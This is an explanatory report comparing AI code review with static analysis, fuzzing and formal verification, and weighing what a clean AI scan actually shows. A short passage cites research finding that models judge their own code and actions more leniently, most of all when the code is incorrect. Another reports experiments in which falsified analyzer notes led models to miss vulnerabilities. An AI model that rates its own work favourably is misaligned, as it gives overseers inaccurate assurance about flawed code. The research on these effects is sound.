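# AI code review and the risk that it displaces static analysis, fuzzing and formal verification

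## What static analysis, fuzzing, proofs and AI review each promise

Programmers have long looked for defects by reading code and by running static analyzers, which examine a program without executing it, and fuzzers, which run it on large numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. For a small amount of critical software, they also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that the program meets a precise statement of what it must do. Large language models (LLMs) now review code too, and they find serious flaws that the older tools missed for years. Will organisations spend less on the older methods as a result, and what would they lose if they did?

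What static analysis, fuzzing, proofs and AI review each promise depends largely on what it means when they report no bugs. That result can mean anything from "no bug of this kind exists" to "nothing turned up this time".

### Misses, false alarms and repeatability

A method is *sound* if, within its stated assumptions, it never misses a bug of the class it covers. The aviation standard DO-333, quoted in Chapman's *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software*, similarly describes a sound analysis as one that "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) notes that people also call a testing tool sound when every error it reports is genuine, however many it misses. This is close to the opposite property, and a clean result is evidence that such bugs are absent only if the tool is sound in the first sense.

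*Recall* is the share of real defects that a method reports. A sound tool has perfect recall for its class of bug. For any other tool, recall is hard to measure because nobody has a list of all the bugs in a large program. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, which describes the company's analyzers Infer and Zoncolan, calls the number of missed bugs "notoriously difficult to quantify". The team counted only the misses it learned about in other ways, such as from crash logs or outsiders' bug reports. It had observed about 11 for Zoncolan, which is only a lower bound on the total.

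A *false alarm* is a report of a defect that cannot occur in any run of the program. On their site Abseil, Google's engineers use a broader notion, the "effective false positive", which is any report after which the developer took no positive action, even if the report was correct. In practice, a tool's survival depends on this broader notion. According to *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, written by the makers of the commercial analyzer Coverity, a false-alarm rate above 30% easily causes trouble. People start to ignore the tool, then label true bugs as false because they no longer trust it. When the company had to choose between finding more bugs and raising fewer false alarms, it typically chose fewer false alarms.

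A tool is *reproducible* if the same version always gives the same result on the same code with the same settings.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no analyzer can avoid both misses and false alarms on every program. His theorem covers any question about program behaviour whose answer is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others. Every such question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for all programs.

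No checker can always finish and correctly report, for every program, whether it can ever write outside an array. If such a checker existed, we could take any program P and build a program Q that simulates P inside a safe interpreter and, if the simulation ends, writes to the eleventh slot of a ten-slot array. Q would write out of bounds exactly when P halts, so running the checker on Q would reveal whether P halts. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

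Møller and Schwartzbach apply the same argument to the question of whether a variable always keeps the value 17. They also prove the stronger result that no analyzer can decide whether a program may fail, even if it only has to handle programs that always halt, so infinite loops are not the only obstacle.

A tool builder has to accept false alarms in exchange for soundness, accept misses so that every report can be genuine, or give up full automation and let people supply the hard steps of a proof. Lecture notes from the University of Oregon describe the third option as "relaxing the automation requirement". Many tools have both misses and false alarms, and the definitions in *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) make clear that a noisy tool is not necessarily thorough.

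The theorem concerns all programs at once, so a tool may still be exactly right about a particular program. The theorem also doesn't rule out soundness, which is easy to achieve on its own, since a tool that flags every line of code never misses a bug. It is harder to make a sound tool that raises few enough alarms for somebody to read them.

### Static analysis, from pattern matching to abstract interpretation

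A static analyzer checks code against a set of rules and produces a list of warnings. Vendors sell analyzers that look for security flaws as static application security testing (SAST), a label that covers techniques of very different strength.

The simplest form of static analysis is pattern matching. A rule describes a suspicious pattern in the code, such as a call to a function that programmers should no longer use, and the tool lists every match. Slightly more complex rules apply to a path through the program. Coverity's makers give the example "acquired locks must be released". To check this rule, the tool looks for a call to `lock()` with no `unlock()` after it. A clean result means that no code the tool examined matched the rule.

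Data-flow analysis tracks where values go. In its most common security form, taint analysis, the tool marks data that comes from an untrusted user and follows it through assignments and function calls. It warns if the data can reach a sensitive operation, such as opening a file, without passing a check. Such tools are powerful because they follow values across many functions. Infer found a crash in the encryption library OpenSSL by detecting that a function could return a null pointer, an address that points to nothing. The null came from a chain of calls five functions deep, and the full trace had 61 steps.

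*AI-Driven Code Analysis*, a briefing from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes conventional rule-based analysis as comparing code with known vulnerability signatures. That description fits pattern matchers but not Infer, so a claim that AI review beats "static analysis" means little unless we know which kind it beat.

Abstract interpretation is the technique that can be sound. The analyzer in effect runs the program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. In *interval analysis*, each description is a range, so the analyzer might record that i is from 0 to 9 rather than that i is 3. Each description must cover every value that could occur.

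### A loop checked for every input at once

Here is a small program that fills the start of a ten-slot array with zeros. The slots are numbered 0 to 9, and the user chooses how many to fill.

```
int a[10];
int n = input();          // any integer at all
if (n > 10) n = 10;
int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    a[i] = 0;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

Interval analysis determines in three rounds whether `a[i]` can ever fall outside the array, even though ordinary 32-bit integers allow about 4.3 billion inputs.

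After the `if`, the analyzer has n in the range [−∞, 10]. When the program reaches the loop, i is in [0, 0]. The analyzer then looks for a range for i that holds at the top of the loop on every iteration. At each step of this search, it takes its current guess and keeps only the values that can pass the test `i < n`, which are at most 9 because n is at most 10. It then adds 1 for `i = i + 1` and merges the result with the starting range [0, 0].

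| Round | i at the top of the loop | i where `a[i]` executes | i after adding 1 | Merged with the start | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [1, 1] | [0, 1] | The range grew, so widen to [0, ∞] |
| 2 | [0, ∞] | [0, 9] | [1, 10] | [0, 10] | This fits inside [0, ∞], so the guess holds; tighten to [0, 10] |
| 3 | [0, 10] | [0, 9] | [1, 10] | [0, 10] | No change, so stop |

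The jump to infinity after round 1 is *widening*. Without it, the range would grow by one each round, to [0, 2], [0, 3] and so on, which is tolerable for a bound of 10 but impractical for a bound of a billion. So when a bound moves, the analyzer immediately sets it to infinity. A prompt in *Understanding Formal Reasoning Failures in LLMs as Abstract Interpreters* (2025) gives an example in which widening [6, 7] by [9, 10] yields [6, ∞]. The tightening in round 2 is *narrowing*, which recovers some of the precision lost in widening.

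The analyzer's result is a proof. Let F(I) be the range that one round of the loop produces from a range I. The analyzer stopped at a range for which F(I) ⊆ I, so if i is inside I before a round, it is still inside I afterwards. The program begins with i = 0, which is inside [0, 10], so by induction i is in that range every time the program reaches the top of the loop. At the array access, i is between 0 and 9. The analyzer has therefore shown, without running the program, that the access is safe for every input.

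If the loop test used `<=` instead of `<`, the range at the access would become [0, 10], and the analyzer would raise an alarm because slot 10 does not exist. A test with n = 5 would still pass. An analyzer that does less computation might also miss the error. Some tools compute the effect of only a finite number of rounds of a loop, and *Towards security defect prediction with AI* (2018) names the widely used Clang static analyzer as one that relies on such shortcuts by default. A tool that stopped after four rounds of this loop would cover i from 0 to 3 and report nothing.

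Static analysis that covers every possible program behavior also raises false alarms. In a worked example in *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (2026), a variable z stays between 0 and 16, but standard interval analysis with one step of narrowing gives the range [−16, 16]. If z were an array index, the analyzer would warn of negative indexes that can never occur. Sometimes narrowing doesn't tighten the range at all. *Automatic Modular Abstractions for Linear Constraints* (2008) describes a counter that never exceeds 19 but advances only when an outside event happens. The analysis widens the counter's range to infinity, and narrowing doesn't reduce it.

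In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues (2003) made static analysis work on one family of real control programs, using the analyzer that became known as Astrée. They began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so practically every alarm had to be false, and they refined the analyzer to eliminate the false alarms. On their main program, 132,000 lines of C, the number of alarms fell from 1,200 to 11. The effort was worthwhile because people have to check each alarm by hand. They estimated that with a 5% false-alarm rate, a program of a few hundred thousand lines would require several person-years of checking.

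The guarantee has conditions. The programs used a reduced subset of C, with no dynamic memory allocation and restricted use of pointers, and users had to state the range of values that certain hardware registers could deliver. If a sensor sent a value outside its stated range, the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Fuzzing, proofs and AI review

A fuzzer needs a version of the program it can run, a few sample inputs and usually a *fuzz harness*, a small program that feeds inputs into the code under test. The most common kind, a coverage-guided fuzzer, alters a sample input at random, runs the program on it and records which branches of the code executed. If the altered input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it to alter further; otherwise it discards it. Over millions of runs, the inputs reach code deeper in the program. Engineers usually add a memory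 checker, because a write one slot past the end of an array often does not crash the program by itself.

Fuzzing's great advantage is that it produces an input that makes the program fail. Anyone can replay the input and watch the failure, so there is little to argue about unless the harness called the code in a way that no real caller would. A few failures do not replay reliably. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) calls a test *flaky* if two executions on the same program may give different outcomes, and a crash that depends on the timing of two threads is a typical case.

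A clean fuzzing result means only that none of the inputs tried caused a failure. Møller and Schwartzbach quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. They illustrate it with a short C program full of pointer errors that occur only when the argument count `argc` equals 42. Plain coverage guidance is little help here, since an argument count of 41 covers no more code than a count of 3.

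Formal verification takes a program, a specification and a proof that the program satisfies the specification. A *proof checker*, a small program, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. If it accepts the proof, the program meets the specification on every input. Finding the proof is difficult. Blanchet and colleagues thought the main trouble with proof assistants was that people must assist them, in particular by supplying *invariants*, facts like "i stays between 0 and 10" that the interval analysis above found unaided. They added that adapting the proof after a change to the program can take considerable work. This labour is why verified systems such as the operating-system kernel seL4, which took many person-years, have been rare.

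A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, which may leave out something important. If the specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list meets it. The interval analysis has the same limit. It proved that the loop stays inside the array, and would have proved this even if the programmer had meant to clear a different array. A proof also relies on an accurate model of the machine. Blanchet and colleagues noted that the proof tool ESC was unsound for modular arithmetic, in which a number that grows too large wraps round, as integers on real processors do. The specification, machine model and proof checker make up the *trusted base*, the parts that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean.

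In LLM review, a language model reads the code, either alone or as an agent with tools, and reports suspected defects with an explanation. It can find errors that nobody has written a rule for, including some that depend on the code's apparent purpose. CSIS says incorrect findings remain a persistent problem because such a system works by probabilistic inference. A clean result means only that the model reported no defects in that run.

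### Repeatable is not the same as sound

People who defend static analysis against AI review often conflate reproducibility with completeness. Embedded Computing Design's *Embracing Static Analysis in the AI Era* (2026), by an executive of the tool vendor AdaCore, credits static analysis with "rigor, completeness guarantees, and reproducibility", in contrast to the probabilistic output of a model. This can be right for the sound analyzers that some safety-critical projects use. Most commercial SAST tools generally give the same answer twice, but they do not guarantee that the answer is complete, and for the most part their makers never intended them to.

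Coverity is the clearest example of a static analyser that aims for repeatable results without promising to find every error. Its developers wrote openly that it "did not verify the absence of errors" and that unsoundness let them skip whatever caused too many false alarms or too much complexity, including, in extreme cases, whole functions and files. But they worked hard on repeatability because customers wanted the same result from run to run, even after an upgrade. The company tried to keep the change in reported defects below 5% per release. It also banned randomisation, though randomisation would have given simple solutions to many of its hardest computing problems. A bug in how the team's early research tool represented arrays made the tool ignore most array uses for more than nine months, and rerunning it would have produced the same omissions.

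Coverity is not unusual in making unsound choices. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto by program-analysis researchers, says "we are not aware of a single realistic whole-program analysis tool" that makes no such choices deliberately. Tools make them for practical reasons. JavaScript's `eval`, for instance, runs any text as code. A sound analyzer would have to assume that the code might do anything, and would raise too many alarms to be useful, so a practical analyzer treats `eval` as doing nothing unless it can work out the text in advance. Astrée is only a partial counterexample, since it covers a narrow family of programs and rejects constructs that it does not support.

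These gaps would matter less if users could see them. In *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph*, Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026) studied three widely used Java tools that build call graphs, which map which functions can call which. Taint analysis and much else depend on these graphs. They compared the graphs with real runs of benchmark programs and examined 1,459 calls that happened at run time but were missing from the graphs. A missing call makes the analysis miss a vulnerability if it carries tainted data, or raise a false alarm if it leads to an input check. The tools gave no warning in either case. Warning users seems feasible, at least for this kind of gap, since warnings that the researchers added to the tools flagged 74% to 92% of the unsoundness in programs held back for testing.

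Static analyzers can also give different results on the same code. Miao, Mordahl and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Empirical Study of Nondeterministic Behavior in Static Analysis Tools*, found previously unknown cases of this in 8 of 12 popular open-source analyzers. In the cases already on record, the usual causes were concurrency, faulty analysis logic and reliance on the order of unordered data. A sound analyzer could in principle raise different false alarms on each run without ever missing a bug, while an LLM reviewer that gave the same answer every time would still offer no guarantee.

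An unsound tool can still have mathematical support. Facebook's detector for data races, errors in which two threads access the same memory without coordination, neither proves that races are absent nor guarantees that each report is real. However, *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (2018) proves that, under stated assumptions, an idealised version of the tool reports only real races. This gives developers a reason to take the tool's warnings seriously, but not to assume that code without warnings is free of races.

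### What counts as crowding out

*Crowding out* happens when an organisation adopts one method and, as a result, devotes less money, skill or attention to another.

Fuzzing's share of a budget can fall even as spending on it rises. Suppose a company spends $100,000 of a $200,000 code-checking budget on fuzzing. After AI review arrives, the budget grows to $440,000 and fuzzing gets $110,000. Its share has dropped from 50% to 25%, but the company spends more on fuzzing than before. If the budget had instead grown to $240,000 and fuzzing had dropped to $60,000, the share would also be 25%, but the company would have cut its spending on fuzzing by 40%. Only the second case is crowding out, and market-share figures would be the same in both. Stock prices don't show crowding out either, because they reflect investors' expectations rather than how much fuzzing companies do. When Anthropic released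 its AI reviewer Claude Code Security in February 2026, stocks fell sharply across the cybersecurity industry, including those of firms that sell no code analysis. CSIS judged that markets had overreacted, and prices recovered within days.

Displacement also requires that AI review caused the decline. Companies drop tools for many reasons, so a decline after AI review arrives may be unrelated to it. Displacement can also happen with no change in spending, when a firm renews its analyzer licence but nobody reads the warnings any more. A project that would have adopted fuzzing but settles for AI review is a different case, because there was no earlier use to decline and any loss would not show up in a budget.

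How much displacement matters depends on which tool a firm drops. A firm that replaces a pattern matcher with an LLM reviewer loses repeatable results but may well find more bugs. If it drops a sound analyzer or a proof, it no longer knows that a class of bug is absent, and finding more bugs can't establish that.

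## How an AI reviewer reaches a verdict, and what its silence means

A clean AI review can mean that a model read the dangerous code and judged it safe, or that no model read it. The report looks the same in both cases, so the value of a clean result depends on the steps that produced it.

### One review, step by step

*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes an open-source reviewer of the same name and reports how many functions remain after each of its six stages. Korda and Evron ran it on eight projects. On OpenSSL, it started with 15,232 functions and ended with one flaw that it could reproduce.

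The first two stages select context without using a language model. A parser extracts every function and records which functions call which. OpenAnt then finds the entry points, where outside data comes in, and keeps only the functions connected to an entry point by a chain of calls. In OpenSSL, this left 390 functions. OpenAnt packages each with the functions it calls, down to three levels by default, so that a model can assess it without loading the whole project.

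In the third stage, a model with search tools sorts these functions by exposure, and only those it labels exploitable go further (49 in OpenSSL). A second model is then prompted to form a hypothesis about each one, covering what the code does, where its input comes from and what risk follows. This requires tracing data from an outsider to a sensitive operation, much as taint analysis does, but by reading the code instead of applying fixed rules. The second model flagged 28 functions.

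The fifth stage tries to confirm the hypothesis by argument. The prompt tells the model to act as a remote attacker with a browser but no server access or administrator password. The model must attempt several attacks and record where each one fails, and attacks that harm only the attacker don't count. Three OpenSSL findings survived this stage. In the last stage, a model writes an exploit for each finding and a disposable environment to run it in. If the test itself breaks, the model can repair it up to three times. One of the OpenSSL exploits worked.

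Across all eight projects, OpenAnt flagged 376 functions, kept 190 after the simulated attacks and reproduced 144, for a total of $1,461. Korda and Evron used Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which newer models have long overtaken, but the main commercial products work similarly. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, Codex Security first writes a *threat model*, which describes what the system does, what it trusts and where it is exposed. It then searches for flaws and, where possible, tests them in a sandbox. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* also describes a threat model, followed by a scan and several rounds in which Claude reviews its own findings.

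Claude Security then ranks the remaining findings by how exploitable they are in that particular system. For example, an SQL injection flaw lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. If the flaw is on a page that requires a login, Claude Security rates it high if the attacker could read and change data, but medium if it exposes a few non-sensitive fields.

### Code that no model reads

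The filters that make such a review affordable also discard code, and more than 97% of OpenSSL's functions never reached a model. Skipping them is sensible if the call graph is right, but the call graphs that Rafieian, Hicks and Wei examined lacked many real calls, and one missing call could make OpenAnt treat a reachable function as unreachable. The three-level limit could also hide bugs. The OpenSSL bug that Infer found came from a null pointer five functions deep, which is beyond the default limit of OpenAnt's detection stage, although the models in the stages before and after it can search more widely.

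An AI reviewer can also miss a flaw because of its threat model. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* advises users to edit the threat model when findings are missing from the areas they care about, because the edits change the context of later scans. Anthropic warns that Claude writes the threat model from the code and so can miss how a company deploys that code. Dismissed findings don't reappear in future scans, so one user's mistake can keep a real flaw out of every later report.

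*The History Is the Detector* (2026) shows that a review system can miss most vulnerabilities before its model gives any verdict. The system, BugStone-E2E, uses rules drawn from past vulnerabilities to list suspicious places in the code, and a model then judges each place. The researchers tested it on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, in which people had since found 21 vulnerabilities. Sixteen never reached the model, because the rules failed to list fourteen and a filter removed two more. Of the five that did, a typical run reported one, and a better model could have raised that to five at most.

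A reviewer can at least disclose such gaps. Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities*, the manual for a version of the scanner that runs on the user's machine, describes a section in each report listing what the scan did and did not examine. That section may be the most useful part of the report for anyone interpreting a clean result.

### Two scans of the same code

Anthropic tells users that Claude Security's scans are "stochastic by design", meaning that chance affects them. A language model draws each next word from a set of probabilities, and an agent makes many such draws as it decides which file to open or which lead to follow. According to *Agentic Security* (2026), if each of L decisions has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way twice, two whole runs match with probability at most κ^L. With κ at 99% and 200 decisions, that limit is about 13%. Lowering the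 model's "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, helps less than reducing the number of decisions.

Two runs can take different paths to the same bug, so the overlap between their findings matters more than whether their paths match. *The History Is the Detector* scanned Pillow ten times with GPT-5 mini, asking it to judge the same 8,115 places each time. *Mjolnir* (2026) scanned firmware and hardware designs five times with Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five Claude configurations five times each on ten small JavaScript projects. They work for Snyk, which sells a static analyzer, and sorted the models' reports by whether that analyzer had found the same type of flaw.

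| Study | Runs | Distinct findings | In every run | In only one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The History Is the Detector* | 10 | 243 | 56 | 55 |
| *Mjolnir* | 5 | 25 | 3 | 16 |
| Tal and colleagues, reports that Snyk's analyzer did not match | 5 | 161 | 22 | 80 |

The reports that matched Snyk's analyzer were much more consistent, with 134 of 158 appearing in all five runs. The model reliably reports familiar flaws such as command injection, and most of the variation is in its other reports.

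The Pillow figures also show that a reviewer's verdicts can be mostly consistent while its findings vary from run to run. GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 93% of the places it judged, but only 23% of its findings appeared in all ten. Most of the places were plainly harmless, and the model cleared them every time. Most of the findings were borderline cases, where its verdict changed between runs.

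Many one-off findings may be false, since the Pillow runs stopped before any test. But confirmed flaws also vary from run to run. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran each of 24 configurations twice and counted only flaws that an outside check had confirmed. The Jaccard index, which is the number of flaws found in both runs divided by the number found in either, ranged from 0.35 to 0.83 depending on the model.

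Consistent results aren't always correct, however. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models three times each on known flaws in WordPress plugins. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, at 95%, but it also had the most flaws that it missed on all three tries. In one of Snyk's test projects, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection in a function that only writes the query to a log. In another, all 25 reported one that is probably real and that Snyk's own analyzer had missed.

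Repeating the scan helps up to a point. On Pillow, three runs found on average 76% of what ten runs found, and five found 86%. But even ten runs reported only four of the 21 known vulnerabilities, because repeating the scan doesn't recover code that the earlier stages discarded.

### A different model under the same name

Coverity's customers knew when they had upgraded to a new release, but users of a hosted model may not know when the model changes. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, warn that an undated model name can later refer to a different model, and they used dated versions where the vendor offered them. Anthropic identifies the model behind Claude Security's scans only as "Claude Mythos" and adds that some subcomponents may use other models. Its local scanner records the version of the code, the effort setting and how thoroughly the run was verified in each report, but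 the manual doesn't list the model's version as one of the recorded items.

Changing the model can greatly change the results. On the same 8,115 places in Pillow, GPT-5.5 reported 127 findings, Gemini 3.1 Pro 36 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 8. In *Mjolnir*, the first step that reviews candidate findings closed 47% of them with Gemini 4 Argon and 97% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, though a closed finding isn't necessarily false. An update within one product line would probably change less than a switch between vendors. Still, a team whose weekly scan drops from 127 findings to 8 can't tell from the list whether the code improved or the model changed.

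### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a C function that removes an entry from a cache. The function calls `cache_remove`, which takes the entry out of an index but doesn't free its memory. It then frees the memory and passes the entry's name to a log. That last step is a *use-after-free*, a bug in which a program uses memory it has already given up. An outdated comment suggests that `cache_remove` does more than it does. The model accepted the comment, concluded that `cache_remove` had freed the memory, and reported a use-after-free on the next line, where there isn't one. Its verdict of "vulnerable" was correct, but a developer who trusted its explanation would have repaired the wrong line.

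Two security experts checked such explanations from four models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 64 pairs of functions, each consisting of a function with a use-after-free and its patched version. The models' verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. They named the correct type of flaw for only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. Between 19% and 34% of the answers relied on claims that nobody could verify from the code supplied, such as what another function does. Claude Sonnet 5 made claims about outside facts, such as earlier published vulnerabilities, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong.

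To check reasoning on a larger scale, Hu and colleagues had six models fill in a structured record of which pointers exist, where the program allocates and frees memory, and along which paths. A program called VERA compared the records with the code, mostly by fixed rules. The records behind right verdicts had about as many errors as those behind wrong ones. For instance, 39% of the records in both groups contained a faulty change of state, such as memory marked as freed where nothing frees it.

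Some of these errors may be slips in filling in a long form, and the models saw only excerpts of code. An agent that could open `cache_remove` would be more likely to notice that the comment was out of date. But flawed reasoning is a bigger problem for clean results than for bug reports, because a developer can check the explanation in a bug report, while a reviewer that clears a function usually leaves nothing that anyone reads. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 cleared a piece of Linux kernel code because, it said, the kernel by convention always passes it a valid argument. Nothing in the code it was given supported this.

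### False assurances and false alarms

Many review systems also give the model notes from a static analyzer. Liu and Gao tested what happens when the notes are wrong. They took 916 pairs of vulnerable and patched C and C++ functions and wrote an analyzer that lists, for each risky operation, which checks protect it and which are missing. Then they falsified some of the notes. For a false assurance, they listed a missing check as present. One such note listed line 12 as ensuring that an index was not negative, although line 12 read `return -1;`. For a false alarm, they listed an existing check as missing. They ran 16,572 audits across eleven model configurations from four vendors, comparing false notes with true notes about the same operations.

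False assurances made some models miss more vulnerabilities. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances, while GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 lost 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly lower the accuracy of any of the eleven models. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on patched functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because they prompted the model to look for the check, which the patched code contained.

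The models could often have caught the false assurances. In its written answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Unlike an alarm, an assurance gives the model nothing specific to look for and a reason to stop looking. When separately prompted to check every claim against the code, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of the individual false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

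Telling the model to be careful didn't reliably fix the problem. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions, but only by an insignificant 8 points on another set. Checking the notes in a separate step worked better, raising deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new functions. A second model gained only half as much, and that gain could have been chance.

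Liu and Gao invented the false notes and tested short functions in isolation, so the size of the effect in a real pipeline is uncertain. But a model that treats a lack of warnings from an unsound analyzer as proof of safety could make the same mistake and skip code that the analyzer failed to cover. The outdated comment about `cache_remove` misled a model in much the same way.

### What "no findings" tells us

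If we know how often a reviewer misses flaws and how often it flags sound code, we can work out how likely a module is to be flawed when the reviewer stays silent. Suppose, for illustration, that a module has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the reviewer flags 70% of flawed modules (its recall) and 20% of sound ones. It then stays silent on 30% of flawed modules and 80% of sound ones.

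Out of 1,000 modules, 100 have a flaw and 900 don't. The reviewer is silent on 30 of the flawed ones and 720 of the sound ones. Of the 750 modules with a clean result, 30 are flawed, or 4%. In general, if p is the chance of a flaw before the review, r the recall and f the share of sound modules that the reviewer flags:

P(flaw | silence) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

A second reviewer with the same rates can lower the 4% further, but how much depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

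| Who is silent | Flawed modules | Sound modules | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reviewed yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One reviewer | 30 | 720 | 4% |
| Two, with independent errors | 9 | 576 | 1.5% |
| Two, where the second copies the first half the time | 19.5 | 648 | 2.9% |
| Two that always agree | 30 | 720 | 4% |

The formula also shows that high recall isn't enough. Silence is reassuring only to the extent that it is more common for sound code than for flawed code. In Liu and Gao's tests without any notes, deepseek-chat found 45% of the vulnerable functions and flagged about 27% of the patched ones. A version of DeepSeek's flash model that reasons before answering found 78% of the vulnerable functions but also flagged 64% of the patched ones. If we again start from a 10% chance of a flaw, silence from deepseek-chat lowers it to about 8%, and silence from the reasoning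 model lowers it to about 6%.

AI reviewers do much better on other tests. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites the benchmark RTLReview-Bench, in which twelve current models reviewed correct and buggy versions of hardware modules. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, though they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. At a miss rate of 3.5%, the chance of a flaw after silence would be below 1%, even for the model that rejected the most correct modules.

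The difference is partly due to the task. The benchmark gave the model each module, whereas a scan of a whole project first has to find the right place to look, and on Pillow the scan missed most of the known vulnerabilities at that step. A recall figure measured in one setting doesn't carry over to another. To know what silence means for its own code, a team would have to measure recall on that code, for example by running the reviewer on old versions with flaws that are now known.

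### When similar models write and review the code

Two AI reviewers are unlikely to make fully independent errors. Hu and colleagues had six models judge the same 1,468 functions. All six missed the same 37 real vulnerabilities and wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions. Neef and colleagues tested models on a flaw in the Responsive Lightbox plugin, and no model found it in any of 90 attempts. Some of these shared errors may reflect hard cases that would defeat many independent reviewers too.

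The Pillow study is more telling because it compares switching models with rerunning the same one. A single scan with GPT-5 mini covered 79% of what another GPT-5 mini scan found, 78% of what GPT-5.5 found, and 72% to 78% of what two versions of GPT-5.6 found. So on this task, moving to a bigger model from the same company added hardly more variety than rerunning the smaller one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one set of mostly multiple-choice tests, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, which suggests that better models alone won't make reviewers independent.

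The problem gets worse if a similar model also wrote the code. A model that gets a library function's behavior wrong may write an unsafe call to it, and a reviewer that makes the same mistake will not flag the call. The flaws left in AI-written code are disproportionately ones the author model missed, so a related reviewer may have lower recall on them than on human mistakes. If recall fell from 70% to 40% in the illustrative calculation, the chance of a flaw after a silent review would rise from 4% to nearly 8%.

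Leniency could add to this. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judge the same action more favourably when the context implies it is their own, and that the effect is largest for incorrect code and harmful actions. The broader evidence on self-preference is mixed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that some early measurements confused bias with quality, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or no such bias in four models when a machine could verify that a proposed correction was right. But a reviewer that isn't lenient can still miss a bug because it lacks the same knowledge the code's author lacked, and asking it to be stricter won't supply that knowledge.

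Mixing models, as defenders of AI review suggest, does help. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, all the configurations together found 265 confirmed security flaws, while the best one alone found 160. *The History Is the Detector* ran five setups on an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL, which contained 64 vulnerabilities that its developers later disclosed. The best setup found 33 and all five together found 43, leaving 21 undetected. Four of these were in assembly code and a header file that none of the systems could parse, so a sixth setup with the same limits would have missed them too.

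Executable tests give a stronger kind of independence, but mainly for the bugs a reviewer reports, because there is no exploit to run when it reports nothing. If an exploit crashes the program, it doesn't matter that the same model wrote the exploit and the report. A failed exploit is weaker evidence, because the model may have misread the code in the same way both times. Of the 46 OpenAnt findings that did not reproduce, 24 were inconclusive and 8 ended in a test error.

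When an AI reviewer doesn't flag a piece of code, independent evidence about that code has to come from a method that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. A fuzzer tries inputs whether or not a model finds the code suspicious. If a sound analyzer reports nothing and its assumptions hold, the code has no bugs of the class it checks for, however closely the AI reviewers agree with one another. A company that replaces its fuzzer with a second pass by the same model still runs two checks, but if the fuzzer had error rates like the reviewer's and made independent errors, the change would raise the chance of a flaw behind two clean results from 1.5% towards 4%.

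## What each method finds and misses in direct comparisons

In recent tests on known security flaws, AI agents found several times as many as popular static analyzers did, including most of those the analyzers found. But on Google's JavaScript engine, a fuzzer and an AI reviewer each found vulnerabilities that the other missed. A company may therefore lose much more by giving up a fuzzer than by giving up a static analyzer.

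### AI agents and static analyzers on the same flaws

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven tools on 265 known vulnerabilities in real C, C++ and Java projects, running each tool on the types of flaw it supports. The tools had to search whole projects instead of judging short excerpts. Four were conventional analyzers: SpotBugs, the Clang static analyzer, the pattern matcher Semgrep, and CodeQL, which queries code as if it were a database. Five were research systems that build a language model into a fixed analysis procedure. The other two were general coding agents without internet search, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A tool got credit for a vulnerability if it reported the code responsible.

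| Type of flaw | Known cases | Claude Code | Codex | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory never freed (C/C++) | 50 | 40 | 34 | 3 |
| Use-after-free (C/C++) | 25 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Use of a null pointer (C/C++) | 35 | 16 | 22 | 12 |
| Path traversal, which exposes files outside the intended folder (Java) | 49 | 44 | 37 | 16 |
| Injection of commands, scripts or code (Java) | 56 | 38 | 23 | 1 |
| Files and other resources never closed (Java) | 50 | 45 | 39 | 5 |
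| All | 265 | 192 | 165 | 37 |

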